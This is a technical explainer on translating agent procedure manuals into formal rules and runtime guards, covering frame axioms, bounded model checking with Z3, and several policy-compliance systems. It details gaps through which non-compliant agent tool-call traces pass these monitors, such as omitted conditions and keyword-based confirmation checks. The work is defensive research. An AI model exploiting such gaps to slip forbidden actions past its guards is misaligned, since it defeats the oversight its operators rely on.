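The model printed in *MANTRA*'s appendix lacks `inventory_checked`. Its picker transition requires only that the item is in stock, so it permits the run in which the agent skipped the inventory check and guessed correctly. The appendix's next example, about a conflict between the model and the checks, does require the variable for assigning a picker. The version above adds the variable, has `check_inventory` set it, and requires it for both picker assignments and purchase orders.

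A manual that requires a lookup before an action usually needs one variable for the fact being looked up, such as `in_stock`, and another for whether the agent has looked, such as `inventory_checked`. The second is easy to omit because the first seems to cover it already.

The language can also express numbers, text, lists and fixed sets of options. For instance, the full manual requires a signature for hardware worth over $2,000. In a model that Anand and colleagues generated for a laptop order, the tool for setting delivery options has the postcondition that `signature_required` becomes true if the item's value exceeds the threshold.

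### Why unmentioned variables must stay the same

The transitions above specify what each call changes but not what it leaves unchanged. A person assumes that consulting the portal does not put a monitor back in the warehouse, but in ordinary logic a rule implies nothing about variables it does not mention.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, known as the frame problem, in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. Rules that give only the effects of painting and moving do not imply that the object in the garden is blue, because moving it might have changed its colour. The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which are rules such as "moving an object does not change its colour". With *M* actions and *N* properties, this can take almost *M* × *N* rules. The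 procurement model has 4 tools and 5 variables, which makes 20 tool–variable pairs. The tool changes the variable in only 4 of these pairs, so the model would need 16 frame axioms for the rest.

*On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the same problem for software. In some programming tools, the programmer lists what a procedure may change, and the tool assumes that everything else stays fixed. The keyword for this list is `modifies` in Dafny and `assignable` in JML (*AutoFrame*, 2018).

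*MANTRA*'s compiler works out the list from the postconditions. If $\text{Mod}(t)$ is the set of variables that appear under `next` in the postconditions of tool *t*, the compiler adds

$$\bigwedge_{v\notin\text{Mod}(t)} x'(v)=x(v),$$

which means that every other variable keeps its value. Anand and colleagues note that this removes a common error by LLMs, which forget to write out what does not change.

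Suppose the monitor is out of stock, and the agent checks the inventory and then creates a purchase order without consulting the portal. The order requires `legacy_checked` to be true. No call has made it true, but without the frame axiom nothing keeps it false. The model permits a trace if any suitable states exist, so a solver can set `legacy_checked` to true, and the forbidden order passes. Leaving out frame axioms only removes conditions, so it can never make a model stricter.

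The automatic rule can leave a variable unconstrained when a postcondition is conditional. In the laptop model, `signature_required` appears under `next`, so the frame axiom does not hold it fixed when the agent sets delivery options. For a $500 keyboard, the condition "if the value exceeds $2,000" is false, so the postcondition imposes nothing and the variable can take either value after the call. This is harmless in the laptop model because no precondition depends on the signature. In a model where one does, the author needs a second postcondition stating that the variable stays unchanged for items worth $2,000 or less.

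### Unrolling the model to four calls

A solver needs a finite formula to search for traces. Bounded model checking provides one by limiting traces to *h* calls and creating a separate copy of the variables for each point in the trace. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced the method in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. Planning researchers already had a similar encoding, which *A Good Snowman is Hard to Plan* (2023) attributes to 1992 work by Kautz and Selman.

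For *h* = 4, *MANTRA*'s compiler creates one tool variable for each step, $t_0$ to $t_3$. Its value is a number that stands for a tool:

| Value | Tool |
|---|---|
| 0 | `check_inventory` |
| 1 | `check_legacy_portal` |
| 2 | `assign_warehouse_picker` |
| 3 | `create_purchase_order` |
| 4 | no call (no-op) |

The compiler also creates five states, $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_4$, one before the first step and one after each step. Each state has five true-or-false variables, making 25 unknowns in total. Each step also has variables for its call's arguments, but no condition in the procurement model depends on them.

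The preconditions and postconditions become implications. With the names shortened to *stock*, *checked*, *portal*, *picker* and *ordered*, the compiler writes the following for every *i* from 0 to 3:

$$\begin{aligned}
t_i=0&\Rightarrow \textit{checked}_{i+1}\\
t_i=1&\Rightarrow \textit{portal}_{i+1}\\
t_i=2&\Rightarrow \textit{stock}_i\wedge\textit{checked}_i\wedge\textit{picker}_{i+1}\\
t_i=3&\Rightarrow \neg\textit{stock}_i\wedge\textit{checked}_i\wedge\textit{portal}_i\wedge\textit{ordered}_{i+1}
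\end{aligned}$$

Preconditions apply to the state before the call, with index *i*, and postconditions to the state after it, with index *i* + 1. The frame axiom adds equalities for the remaining variables. For a purchase order, these are

$$t_i=3\Rightarrow \textit{stock}_{i+1}=\textit{stock}_i\wedge\textit{checked}_{i+1}=\textit{checked}_i\wedge\textit{portal}_{i+1}=\textit{portal}_i\wedge\textit{picker}_{i+1}=\textit{picker}_i.$$

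Traces with fewer than four calls end in no-ops, which copy the whole state forward:

$$t_i=4\Rightarrow\sigma_{i+1}=\sigma_i,\qquad t_i=4\Rightarrow t_{i+1}=4.$$

The implication on the right applies only up to *i* = 2 and forces every step after a no-op to also be a no-op. Without it, a trace of two calls could occupy the four steps in six ways, and the solver would have to check all of them.

Finally, the compiler fixes the initial state from the facts of the task. If the monitor is out of stock and nobody has done anything yet, all five variables are false in $\sigma_0$. The formula then permits this run:

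| State | Next step | *stock* | *checked* | *portal* | *picker* | *ordered* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_0$ | `check_inventory` | false | false | false | false | false |
| $\sigma_1$ | `check_legacy_portal` | false | true | false | false | false |
| $\sigma_2$ | `create_purchase_order` | false | true | true | false | false |
| $\sigma_3$ | no-op | false | true | true | false | true |
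| $\sigma_4$ | | false | true | true | false | true |

The purchase order's preconditions all hold in $\sigma_2$, so the solver reports that the formula is satisfiable and returns these values.

Now suppose the agent skips the portal, so that $t_0=0$ and $t_1=3$. The inventory check makes *checked* true in $\sigma_1$, and the frame axiom keeps *portal* false there. But $t_1=3$ requires *portal* to be true in $\sigma_1$. No choice of values satisfies both conditions, so the solver reports the formula as unsatisfiable.

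Up to four calls to four tools give 341 possible sequences. For an item that is out of stock, the model permits 45 of them. Without the frame axiom it would permit 171, because it would then restrict only the first call. For an item in stock, the model permits 63 sequences with the extra variable `inventory_checked` and would permit 121 without it.

The solver can also search for a sequence instead of judging a given one. *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) gives the general formula as

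$$I(s_0)\wedge T(s_0,s_1)\wedge\dots\wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k)\wedge\neg P(s_k),$$

where *I* describes the initial state, *T* the permitted transitions and *P* a property that should always hold. A company might want to know whether one request could ever lead to both a picker and a purchase order. *P* is then "not both *picker* and *ordered*". If both variables start out false, the solver finds no violation, since a picker needs an item in stock, an order needs one out of stock, and no call changes *stock*.

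The solver's answer depends on the initial state. If the task did not fix the initial value of *picker*, the solver could set it to true and report a violation that no agent caused. *MANTRA* fixes the values that a task specifies, and the solver assigns the rest.

*MANTRA* gives its formulas to Z3, an SMT solver, because many models include numbers and text as well as true-or-false variables.

### Missing and misused variables

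A model can enforce only rules about variables that its author declared and connected to the right tools. The laptop model declares `inventory_checked`, but no transition sets it and no precondition uses it. The model therefore permits an agent to assign a picker without checking the inventory.

The same model also represents waiting incorrectly. When new hardware would take more than seven days to arrive, the manual allows the agent to place a standard order only if no refurbished unit has turned up after 24 hours. The model has a variable for hours elapsed, but no transition changes it, so the frame axiom keeps it constant. If a task starts at zero hours, the agent can never place a standard order. If it starts at 24, the agent can consult the portal and order immediately. Neither problem arises in the published task because its laptop is in stock.

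Models can also be too strict. In one generated model for an airline, `get_user_details` has the precondition that the agent has not yet retrieved the user's details. Looking up the same customer twice would violate this precondition, although nothing in the printed policy passage forbids it.

Like a proposition without parameters, `inventory_checked` does not identify an item, so checking a monitor also permits assigning a picker for a keyboard. An author could add a text variable for the last item checked and compare it with the item in the next call. In *MANTRA*'s example, however, the inventory tool receives a product name, "Dell UltraSharp U2723QE", and the picker tool receives a code, HWM2741, so the comparison would need a table linking product names to codes.

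### Side effects and uncertain results

The frame axiom is wrong when a call has effects missing from the model. If the warehouse has a single monitor, assigning a picker to it should make `in_stock` false. The procurement model leaves `in_stock` true, so it permits a second assignment that sends a picker to an empty shelf. Replacing `in_stock` with a count that falls with each assignment would fix this.

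Researchers call the problem of describing such indirect effects the ramification problem. *Ontology-based Representation and Reasoning on Process Models* (2014) describes one approach, which derives indirect effects from general laws about how variables depend on each other. *MANTRA*'s language has no construct for such laws, so the author must add each indirect effect to every tool that causes it.

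Tools can also fail or return different results from one call to the next. In the procurement model, every call to `assign_warehouse_picker` assigns a picker, even though a real call might time out. The language allows a postcondition with two possible outcomes, but the model permits a trace if any suitable states exist, so the solver can choose the outcome that makes the later calls acceptable. Tool results could rule that outcome out, but *MANTRA*'s traces do not record them. *ToolGate* (2026) also uses a typed state and gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, but it checks the postcondition against the tool's actual output and updates the state only if the output passes.

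All of this assumes that the tools work as described. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used an LLM-based detector to compare each tool's description with its code. The detector found mismatches in 9.9% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. These figures seem credible because, on a sample that people had checked, 96% of the mismatches the detector reported were real, and it found 97% of those present.

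About a quarter of the mismatches, affecting about one tool in 40, were side effects that the description did not mention. One tool that was described as only saving code to a file also changed the file's permissions. Such an effect makes the frame axiom false if the model has a variable for it. Other mismatches undermine preconditions. A trading tool was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders directly. A modeller who trusted that description might leave out the approval step.

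Records of real calls can help LLMs infer a tool's preconditions and effects. Babu and Iyer (2026) tested this in *Contract2Tool* with 100 synthetic tools. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked from documentation, its descriptions led to the correct next tool in 84.1% of 283 steps. With records of the state before and after each call, they led to the correct tool in every step. In one case, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of a particular event. The perfect score may be inflated, because the records came from correct solutions to benchmark tasks. Babu and Iyer also supplied the list of state variables, so the experiment did not test whether an LLM can choose them.

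### The limit of 16 calls

Anand and colleagues kept *h* at 16 because most of their tasks needed only a few calls and higher limits made solving much slower, especially when the solver had to prove that no trace of the required kind exists. Four tools already allow about 5.7 billion sequences of up to 16 calls. The solver does not try them one by one, but each additional step adds another copy of the variables and more combinations to rule out.

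Any trace the solver finds within the limit is one the model allows, but if it finds none, longer traces remain unchecked. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), when a bounded search finds no error, the program verifier CPAchecker reports the program as correct only if the limit covers every repetition of every loop, and otherwise reports "unknown".

For some models, a bounded search is enough to decide whether a property holds. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) defines a completeness threshold as a length *k* such that if a property holds for all traces up to length *k*, it holds for all traces. For properties of single states, such as "never both a picker and a purchase order", this threshold is at most the length of the longest path that never repeats a state, according to *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*.

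In the procurement model, that path has three calls. Whether or not the item is in stock, at most three variables can change, and each can change only once, from false to true. A limit of three calls therefore covers every state the procedure can reach, and a limit of four also covers every call an agent could attempt from those states. Comparing the model with a set of checks may require longer traces, because the checks depend on the order of earlier calls, which the state does not fully record.

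Counters can greatly raise the threshold. If a manual told the agent to close a case after 20 failed attempts to reach a customer, and each attempt took one tool call, no trace of 16 calls would reach the closing step, so a mistake in that rule would go unnoticed.

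## Translating a manual into formal rules

Translation is the weakest step in the process because every later check, proof and score is based on the formal rules rather than the manual's text. If the person or LLM translating the manual misreads a sentence, all of them reproduce the mistake.

The airline policy in *τ-bench*, for example, lets customers cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers can always cancel, while economy passengers can cancel only if they bought travel insurance "and the condition is met". The policy's sentence does not specify the condition.

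In *SOTERIA*, He and colleagues formalized the airline policy of the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench. Apart from the required lookups, their rule permits a cancellation if at least one of four things is true:

$$\textit{business class}\ \vee\ \textit{insured}\ \vee\ \textit{booked at most 24 hours ago}\ \vee\ \textit{cancelled by the airline}$$

The formula, as printed, leaves out the insurance condition. An agent could cancel an insured economy ticket for a customer who had changed their mind, and the trace would still comply with the specification. He and colleagues evidently knew about the condition, because one of their example plans tests whether the reason for cancelling is health or weather, but a plan without that test would also satisfy the formula.

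### Where meaning gets lost

Some instructions are too vague to translate without adding something. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated a clinical policy that tells agents to retrieve only the information they need. Their formal rule forbids any request for more than 50 records. That limit is not in the policy and, according to a comment in the code, is a heuristic chosen because legitimate queries in the recorded runs were typically for 10 records or fewer.

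Exceptions are also easy to lose. The same clinical policy lets an agent mark a request as urgent if the user asks, but an earlier version of the formal rule blocked urgent requests even then. Another passage tells the agent to confirm that the user wants a second, identical entry, but the formal rule forbids duplicates outright because the recorded runs contain no such confirmations.

Other rules, such as the airline's insurance condition, depend on text elsewhere in the manual. If an LLM translates one paragraph at a time, its input may not include the definition it needs.

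Finally, a formula can refer only to things that the tools or the history of the run provide. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system that writes access-control rules, was tested on requests derived from requirements documents in healthcare, education and conference management. Its vocabulary of entities and actions could express 85.4% of the requests, and its rules decided 99.3% of those correctly, so most of its errors came from requests the vocabulary could not express. When the same model wrote the rules directly, the vocabulary covered 80.1% of the requests, but the rules decided only 43.1% of those correctly.

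People find formalization hard too. *MENTOR*, by Anand and colleagues, cites two studies on this point. *Little Tricky Logic* (2023), by Ben Greenman and colleagues, examines misconceptions about LTL. A 2019 controlled experiment by Christoph Czepa and colleagues tested how understandable compliance rules are in three notations, including LTL.

The difficulty is easy to see in the procurement example. Someone who wants to require an inventory check before every picker assignment might write

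$$\textit{assign}\to\mathbf{O}\,\textit{check}$$

and forget the "always" operator in front. The formula looks right, but LTL evaluates it at the first event, so it restricts only the first call. An agent that starts with the legacy portal and then assigns a picker without checking the inventory will pass.

### Three questions about a formal rule

People often call a set of rules "verified" without saying what somebody verified. At least three questions are involved:

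- Is the rule well formed? It has to follow the grammar of its language, and the tools and arguments it names have to exist.
- Is it consistent with something else, such as the other rules or a set of test cases? If one rule requires the customer's consent before every cancellation and another forbids the agent from asking for it, no cancellation can ever comply.
- Does it mean what the manual means?

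A program can answer the first question completely and the second for a given set of rules or tests. Somebody has to read the manual to answer the third. The airline formula without the insurance condition is well formed and contradicts no other rule, so only a comparison with the policy, or with a test that someone derived from the policy, can expose the problem.

### Guard code for each tool

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) translate a policy document into guards, short programs that run just before a tool does. They generate the guards from the document, the tool descriptions and the structure of the company's data.

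An LLM first lists the rules that restrict each tool. For each rule, it quotes the supporting passages from the manual and invents examples of requests that comply with or violate the rule. One violating example for the cancellation tool is a customer's request to cancel an uninsured economy ticket 36 hours after booking.

Another program generates the skeleton of the code, which runs to over 800 lines for the airline. An LLM then turns the examples into tests and fills in the guards. A type checker looks for malformed code, and the LLM keeps revising until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. A domain expert can correct the list of rules and review the finished code.

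Zwerdling and colleagues evaluated the two stages separately on *τ-bench*'s airline policy. For the first stage, they identified by hand which passages apply to each of the 14 tools. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found 77% of those passages, and 88% of the passages it listed were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 57%. Missing a passage is the more serious error because an expert can remove an irrelevant passage more easily than notice a missing one.

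Irrelevant text made the results worse. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.80 on the original policy. It fell to 0.65 when the researchers added unrelated retail policies after the original text, and to 0.71 when they added them before it. Irrelevant airline rules had a similar effect. Real manuals are often much longer than this benchmark's policy, so results on them would probably be worse than those on the original policy.

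For the second stage, the researchers wrote 61 tests for the six tools that change data. Guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from the hand-made list of rules passed 82% of the tests on average, and those it wrote from GPT-4o's list passed 75%. Pass rates for individual tools ranged from 54% to 100%. Guards written by GPT-4o passed only 31%. Many of the failures involved permitted requests, because some guards contained invented code and could not run to the end.

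The type checker in this method checks that a guard is well formed, and the generated tests check that it agrees with the LLM's own examples. If the LLM has misunderstood a passage of the manual, its examples will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the guard will pass the tests. The 61 hand-written tests do measure agreement with the manual, but they were written for the experiment, and a company would have to write its own.

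Newer work reports better results on similar material. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a single model call produced 16 prohibitions for the six data-changing tools in τ²-bench's airline domain, and these gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The two sets of tests differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the increase from 75% to 97% suggests that newer models translate short policies much more reliably. Zwerdling and colleagues' method is also available to practitioners through Langflow, whose *Policies (Beta)* documents a component that generates guards from policies developers write in ordinary language.

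### A generator and two critics

Mondl and colleagues write their rules in Cedar, an authorization language that Amazon Web Services released as open source. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. Their rule set permits everything by default and then adds prohibitions such as this one, shown here in simplified form:

```
forbid(principal, action, resource)
when {
  context.tool == "post_medication_request" &&
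  context.session.pending_write_confirmed == false
};
```

A program first builds a schema from the tool definitions. Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy, and writes candidate rules. A "hard critic", which uses Cedar's own analysis tools, checks the syntax and the schema and looks for contradictions and rules that have no effect. It returns any errors to Gemini 3 Pro, which can try up to three more times. A "soft critic", which uses two calls to the lighter model Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the text.

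The hard critic therefore covers the first question and part of the second. The third depends on the soft critic, an LLM judge, but this critic runs before deployment and people can inspect the rules it approves.

The researchers tested the rules on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used one from earlier work by Hong and colleagues, who had drafted 88 rules with GPT-5.2 and written guardrails by hand for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs and counted how many contained at least one call that Cedar would block:

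| Tasks | Tools | Runs blocked | Runs that tried to write to a record | Of those, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 173 of 300 | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools with Hong's guardrails | 167 of 300 | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 41 of 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools with Hong's guardrails | 42 of 49 | 32 | 32 |

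Mondl and colleagues take the high block rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written guardrails do. The rules do catch things the guardrails allow. But a rule that forbade every tool call would have scored even higher, so a high block rate is not evidence that the rules are accurate. On the ordinary tasks, which are harmless requests, the rules stopped nearly every attempt to write to a record. With typed tools, they also stopped 94 runs that never tried to write anything. The researchers say they measured coverage, not usefulness. To measure accuracy, they would also need to test whether Cedar allows runs that follow the policy.

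Some of the blocking came from constraints outside the translated policy. To make the comparison with Hong's guardrails fair, Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe these constraints from the code of Hong's server, because they could not be derived from the policy text. The block rates combine both kinds of rule.

The two rules that fired most often both concern confirmation. Both fired 416 times because they depend on the same true-or-false value, `pending_write_confirmed`, which becomes true when the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed in their latest message. This is a reasonable translation of the rule about identifying the patient, but the other rule requires the user to confirm the exact content of the entry. Both rules would pass if an agent restated the patient's name and date of birth, received a confirmation, and then submitted a dose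 the user never saw.

Cedar's analysis cannot find this mistake, because ordinary code outside Cedar computes the value. Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls, so this code has to supply all the history the rules depend on. For instance, it decides whether a user asked for urgency by searching the user's messages for words such as "urgent", "hurry" and "asap". This search could also match "not urgent". The correctness of the translation therefore depends on such code as much as on the Cedar rules.

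The published rules also leave out much of the policy. Four of its eight sections have no rules because they cover topics such as clinical reasoning and how the agent presents itself. The rules passed both critics, but that result does not show how much of the policy they cover.

### Labelled traces from another LLM

Anand and colleagues' *MENTOR* adds a cross-check of the translated rules. Its loop uses three LLM agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5 in the main experiments. The translator receives the manual and the tool schema and writes LTL formulas and argument constraints. The evaluator reads the manual, writes test traces that include the tools' replies, and labels each trace compliant or non-compliant. An ordinary program then applies the translator's rules to these traces and reports every disagreement with the labels.

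The translator then revises its rules or contests a label, using the manual to explain why. The evaluator reviews the objection, and the orchestrator settles any remaining disagreement by consulting the manual. The loop ends when the rules and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the translator makes the insurance mistake. If the evaluator writes a trace in which an agent cancels an insured economy ticket because the customer changed their mind, and labels it non-compliant, the program reports a conflict and the translator has to reread the passage. If the evaluator does not think of that case, or misreads the sentence in the same way, the mistake goes undetected. *MANTRA* relies less on the evaluator to think of such cases because it uses a solver to search for traces on which two formal versions give different results.

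The loop answers whether the rules are consistent with the tests, and this provides some evidence about their meaning, because the labels come from a separate reading of the manual. How good that evidence is depends on the models. Anand and colleagues had several models write the rules for *MANTRA*'s Operations manual and then measured how well agents complied with the manual while *MENTOR*'s runtime guard applied those rules. The scores are Pass^3, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task all succeed:

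| Model that wrote the rules | Llama 3.1 8B as agent | Qwen3-8B as agent | Gemma 4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 47% | 68% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8 | 11% | 34% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet | 9% | 34% | 68% |

The rules from the weaker translators may have been no better than no rules. Without a guard, Qwen3-8B complied in all five attempts on 45% of the Operations tasks in the paper's main comparison, and on 28% in another. The 34% in the table required only three successes, which is easier than five, so it is a poor result if the 45% figure is right.

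The pattern was much less clear on a retail manual. Qwen3-8B scored 46% with rules written by Claude Sonnet and 39% with rules written by Claude Opus 5, a difference within the margin of error. Rules written by gpt-5.5 gave the best score for Gemma 4 and the worst for Llama 3.1 8B. Anand and colleagues conclude that their loop needs strong models. The Operations results support this, but the retail results provide little evidence either way. Compliance is also an indirect measure of a translation, since it depends on whether the agent follows the guard's advice.

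Another experiment helps show how much the loop itself contributes. AgentSpec, an earlier guard, has its own rule language and its own method of generating rules, which uses example test cases. Claude Opus 5 wrote AgentSpec rules using both that method and the loop. Across four manuals and four agents, the loop's rules led to better compliance in 6 of 16 comparisons, worse in 7 and the same in 3, even though AgentSpec's method had seen four or five of the benchmark's own test cases for each manual. When the loop wrote rules in *MENTOR*'s language, they outperformed both sets of AgentSpec rules in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The language, and the advice it lets a guard give, seem to account for more of the improvement than the way the rules were written.

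### Proofs and equivalence checks

Whether a proof is stronger evidence than a set of tests depends on what the proof compares. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a security request in ordinary language and a description of the agent. One LLM component writes a policy function that decides whether to allow an action, and another writes the function's preconditions and postconditions.

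The system then refines both in three stages. It first looks for ambiguities and hidden assumptions and puts questions about them to the user. If no user is available, an LLM chooses the most plausible interpretation. Next, it generates tests and revises the function until the function passes them. Finally, Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove the statement

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\;p\;\{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

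which means that if the preconditions hold before the function *p* runs, the postconditions hold when it finishes. When the proof fails, the verifier's error message goes back to the LLM for another revision.

A successful proof shows that two pieces of LLM output, the function and its conditions, are consistent with each other. If the function allows every insured customer to cancel and the postcondition states the same, the proof succeeds even if the manual doesn't allow it. The two pieces are also not independent. The component that revises the conditions receives the previous version of the function as input, so it could change a correct condition to fit faulty code.

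*VeriGuard* addresses meaning most directly when it asks the user questions. A good question here would be "Does any insured customer qualify, or only those with a covered reason?" If an LLM has to answer its own question, it may guess right, but nobody at the airline has confirmed the answer. Miculicich and colleagues evaluated the system on resistance to attacks and on access control. These tests measure whether the guard makes good decisions on those tasks, but they do not compare the generated conditions with the text of a manual.

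*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes a way to find evidence that a formalization is faithful to its source text without a correct answer to compare it against. An LLM translates a legal provision into logic, translates the formula back into ordinary language, and formalizes that text again. A formal tool checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, the system identifies the faulty step and tries to repair it. The researchers applied the method to statutes, including the Texas Transportation Code.

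This round-trip check can expose unstable translations, where the same idea comes out differently each time, but it is less suited to catching omissions. If the first formula lacks the insurance condition, an accurate back-translation will lack it too, and so will the second formula, so the two formulas will be equivalent even though both are wrong. Comparing the back-translation with the original policy would reveal the omission, and a person who cannot read logic could make that comparison.

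Amazon's ARc, which Chenyang An, Sam Bayless and colleagues described in 2025, also formalizes policy documents and is available as a product. It checks statements, such as what a chatbot tells a customer about the rules, so it must translate each statement as well as the policy. A guard on tool calls needs less translation because the calls are already structured data. According to He and colleagues, ARc could reduce the manual work in their own method.

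### How much work human review takes

In *SOTERIA*, an LLM wrote only the first draft of the formal rules. He et al. then inspected the draft, wrote missing rules by hand, and went through the policy clause by clause to make sure that each rule about changing data had at least one formula if a program could check that rule on a trace.

They report that this took a few hours for each of three benchmarks, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the LLM's output. The result was 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the retailer and 41 for a set of office and computing tasks. The airline formulas cover bookings (7), modifications (5), compensation (4), the flow of data between calls (3), transfers to human staff (3) and cancellations (2). A few hours is little work for a company that will use the same rules on thousands of requests. But these policies are short, and a manual like *MANTRA*'s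 cabin-safety manual would take much longer.

He and colleagues found more errors after the first review. While auditing their experimental results, they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. This is sensible engineering, since real runs expose mistakes that are hard to see on paper, but it affects how to read the paper's headline result of zero violations. That count is based on the final formulas, which the researchers revised after seeing some of the results, and the missing insurance condition suggests that errors remained even then.

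*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. An LLM tool drafted rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and people corrected them. The resulting 45 rules take up 583 lines and cover three customer-service policies and 43 tools. Two of the rules are deliberately stricter than the policies, and the paper counts the calls they block separately. Other projects could easily do the same, since a blocked call that the manual allows should not be counted as a violation by the agent.

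The number of rules is a poor measure of how complete a translation is. For roughly the same airline policy, one project has 24 formulas and another has 16 prohibitions. The counts differ because one formula can combine several conditions and because only some projects include lookups and compensation.

Before writing any rules, *AutoCedar* derives a formal target from artifacts that have already passed review. It then uses Cedar's tools to check each draft against that target. On 221 tasks that came with a formal target, it always found rules that met the target. On 200 cases where it had to capture the intended meaning, its rules were equivalent to the correct ones in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the rules directly. Writing rules that satisfy a fixed target is therefore nearly a solved problem for policies of this size, and most of the remaining errors are in the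 target itself.

Reviewers can also use links between rules and text. *MENTOR* stores the source sentence with each rule, and *AutoCedar* traces each condition to the sentences behind it. A reviewer who opens the airline's cancellation rule can then see the words "and the condition is met" beside a formula that has no such condition. The links are less helpful when a sentence has no rule, because a reviewer reading through the rules won't come across that sentence. To find those gaps, the reviewer has to start from the manual, as He and colleagues did, and check which rule covers each clause.

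## Finding translation errors with a solver

The evaluator in *MENTOR* has to think of a test trace that exposes an error in the formal rules. In *MANTRA*, Anand and colleagues leave that search to the solver Z3. An LLM translates the same passage of a manual twice, once as a list of checks for one task and once as a symbolic model of the procedure. Z3 then looks for conflicting traces, which are sequences of tool calls that one version accepts and the other rejects. Neither version is assumed to be correct, so each conflict still has to be traced to a mistake in the checks, the model or the manual.

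### The forward query

The forward query searches for a trace that passes every check but violates the model. Such a trace means the checks are too weak or the model is too strict.

If *C* stands for the checks and *M* for the whole model, the obvious query, $C\wedge\neg M$, gives useless answers. *M* is a long list of conditions joined by "and", so its negation is true as soon as any one of them fails. For example, in the correct run for Maya Torres's monitor, the agent checks the inventory and then assigns a picker. The solver can set *picker* to false after the assignment, which breaks the postcondition of `assign_warehouse_picker`. It then reports a conflict although the agent did nothing wrong. The same can happen in any run with at least one call, so the query almost always finds a conflict.

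A model permits a trace if some choice of states fits it. Showing that the model rejects a trace therefore requires showing that no choice of states fits, but the simple negation is satisfied by a single choice that doesn't fit.

Anand and colleagues therefore split the model into three parts and negate only one:

$$\Phi_{\text{fwd}}=C\wedge M_{\text{bg}}\wedge M_{\text{post}}\wedge\neg M_{\text{pre}}$$

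$M_{\text{pre}}$ and $M_{\text{post}}$ contain the preconditions and postconditions of the tools that the checks mention, and $M_{\text{bg}}$ contains all the conditions on the other tools. The query also fixes the initial state from the facts of the task. Because the postconditions must now hold, the solver can no longer produce a state in which an assigned picker is missing. It must find a run in which the agent calls one of the mentioned tools too early or in the wrong circumstances.

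This split can hide translation errors. Suppose the LLM omits the check that forbids purchase orders for Maya's monitor, and no other check mentions `create_purchase_order`. The tool then belongs to $M_{\text{bg}}$, whose conditions must hold, so the solver only considers runs in which every purchase order is legitimate. No purchase order is legitimate for an item in stock, so the query never returns the run "check, assign, order", even though that run passes the checks and violates the model. Negating the preconditions of every tool would catch the omission, but it would also produce conflicts about tools that have little to do with the task.

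### The conflict over the monitor

The published example comes from an early version of Maya's task. The checks required the agent to call both `check_inventory` and `assign_warehouse_picker` but allowed either order. The model required the inventory check to come first, because its picker transition could occur only if `inventory_checked` was true.

Z3 returned a trace of two calls:

| Step | Call | *checked* before the call | Precondition |
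|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `assign_warehouse_picker` (item HWM2741, quantity 1) | false | fails |
| 1 | `check_inventory` (Dell UltraSharp U2723QE) | false | none |

The trace satisfies every part of the forward query. Both required calls occur, and the postconditions hold throughout, since *picker* becomes true after step 0 and *checked* after step 1. However, the agent assigns a picker at step 0, before anyone has looked at the inventory.

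In this case the model was right and the checks were incomplete. The repair added one check:

```
precedes(check_inventory, assign_warehouse_picker)
```

The returned trace fails this check, and Anand and colleagues write that the inconsistency disappears.

### Testing the repair

Some inconsistency should remain under the paper's definitions. `precedes` accepts the run "assign, check, assign" because one correctly ordered pair is enough. But the assignment at step 0 still breaks the precondition, so the forward query should return this run in the next round.

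Before the repair, the forward query for the procurement model has 32 solutions of up to four calls, when calls are distinguished only by tool name. Adding `precedes` leaves 9 of them, the shortest of which is "assign, check, assign".

The grammar has two other checks that exclude this run, but only one of them is correct:

| Calls in the trace | `precedes(check, assign)` | `before(no_call(assign), check)` | `after(assign, check)` | Model |
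|---|---|---|---|---|
| assign, check | fail | fail | fail | rejects |
| assign, check, assign | pass | fail | fail | rejects |
| check, assign | pass | pass | pass | permits |
| check, assign, check | pass | fail | pass | permits |

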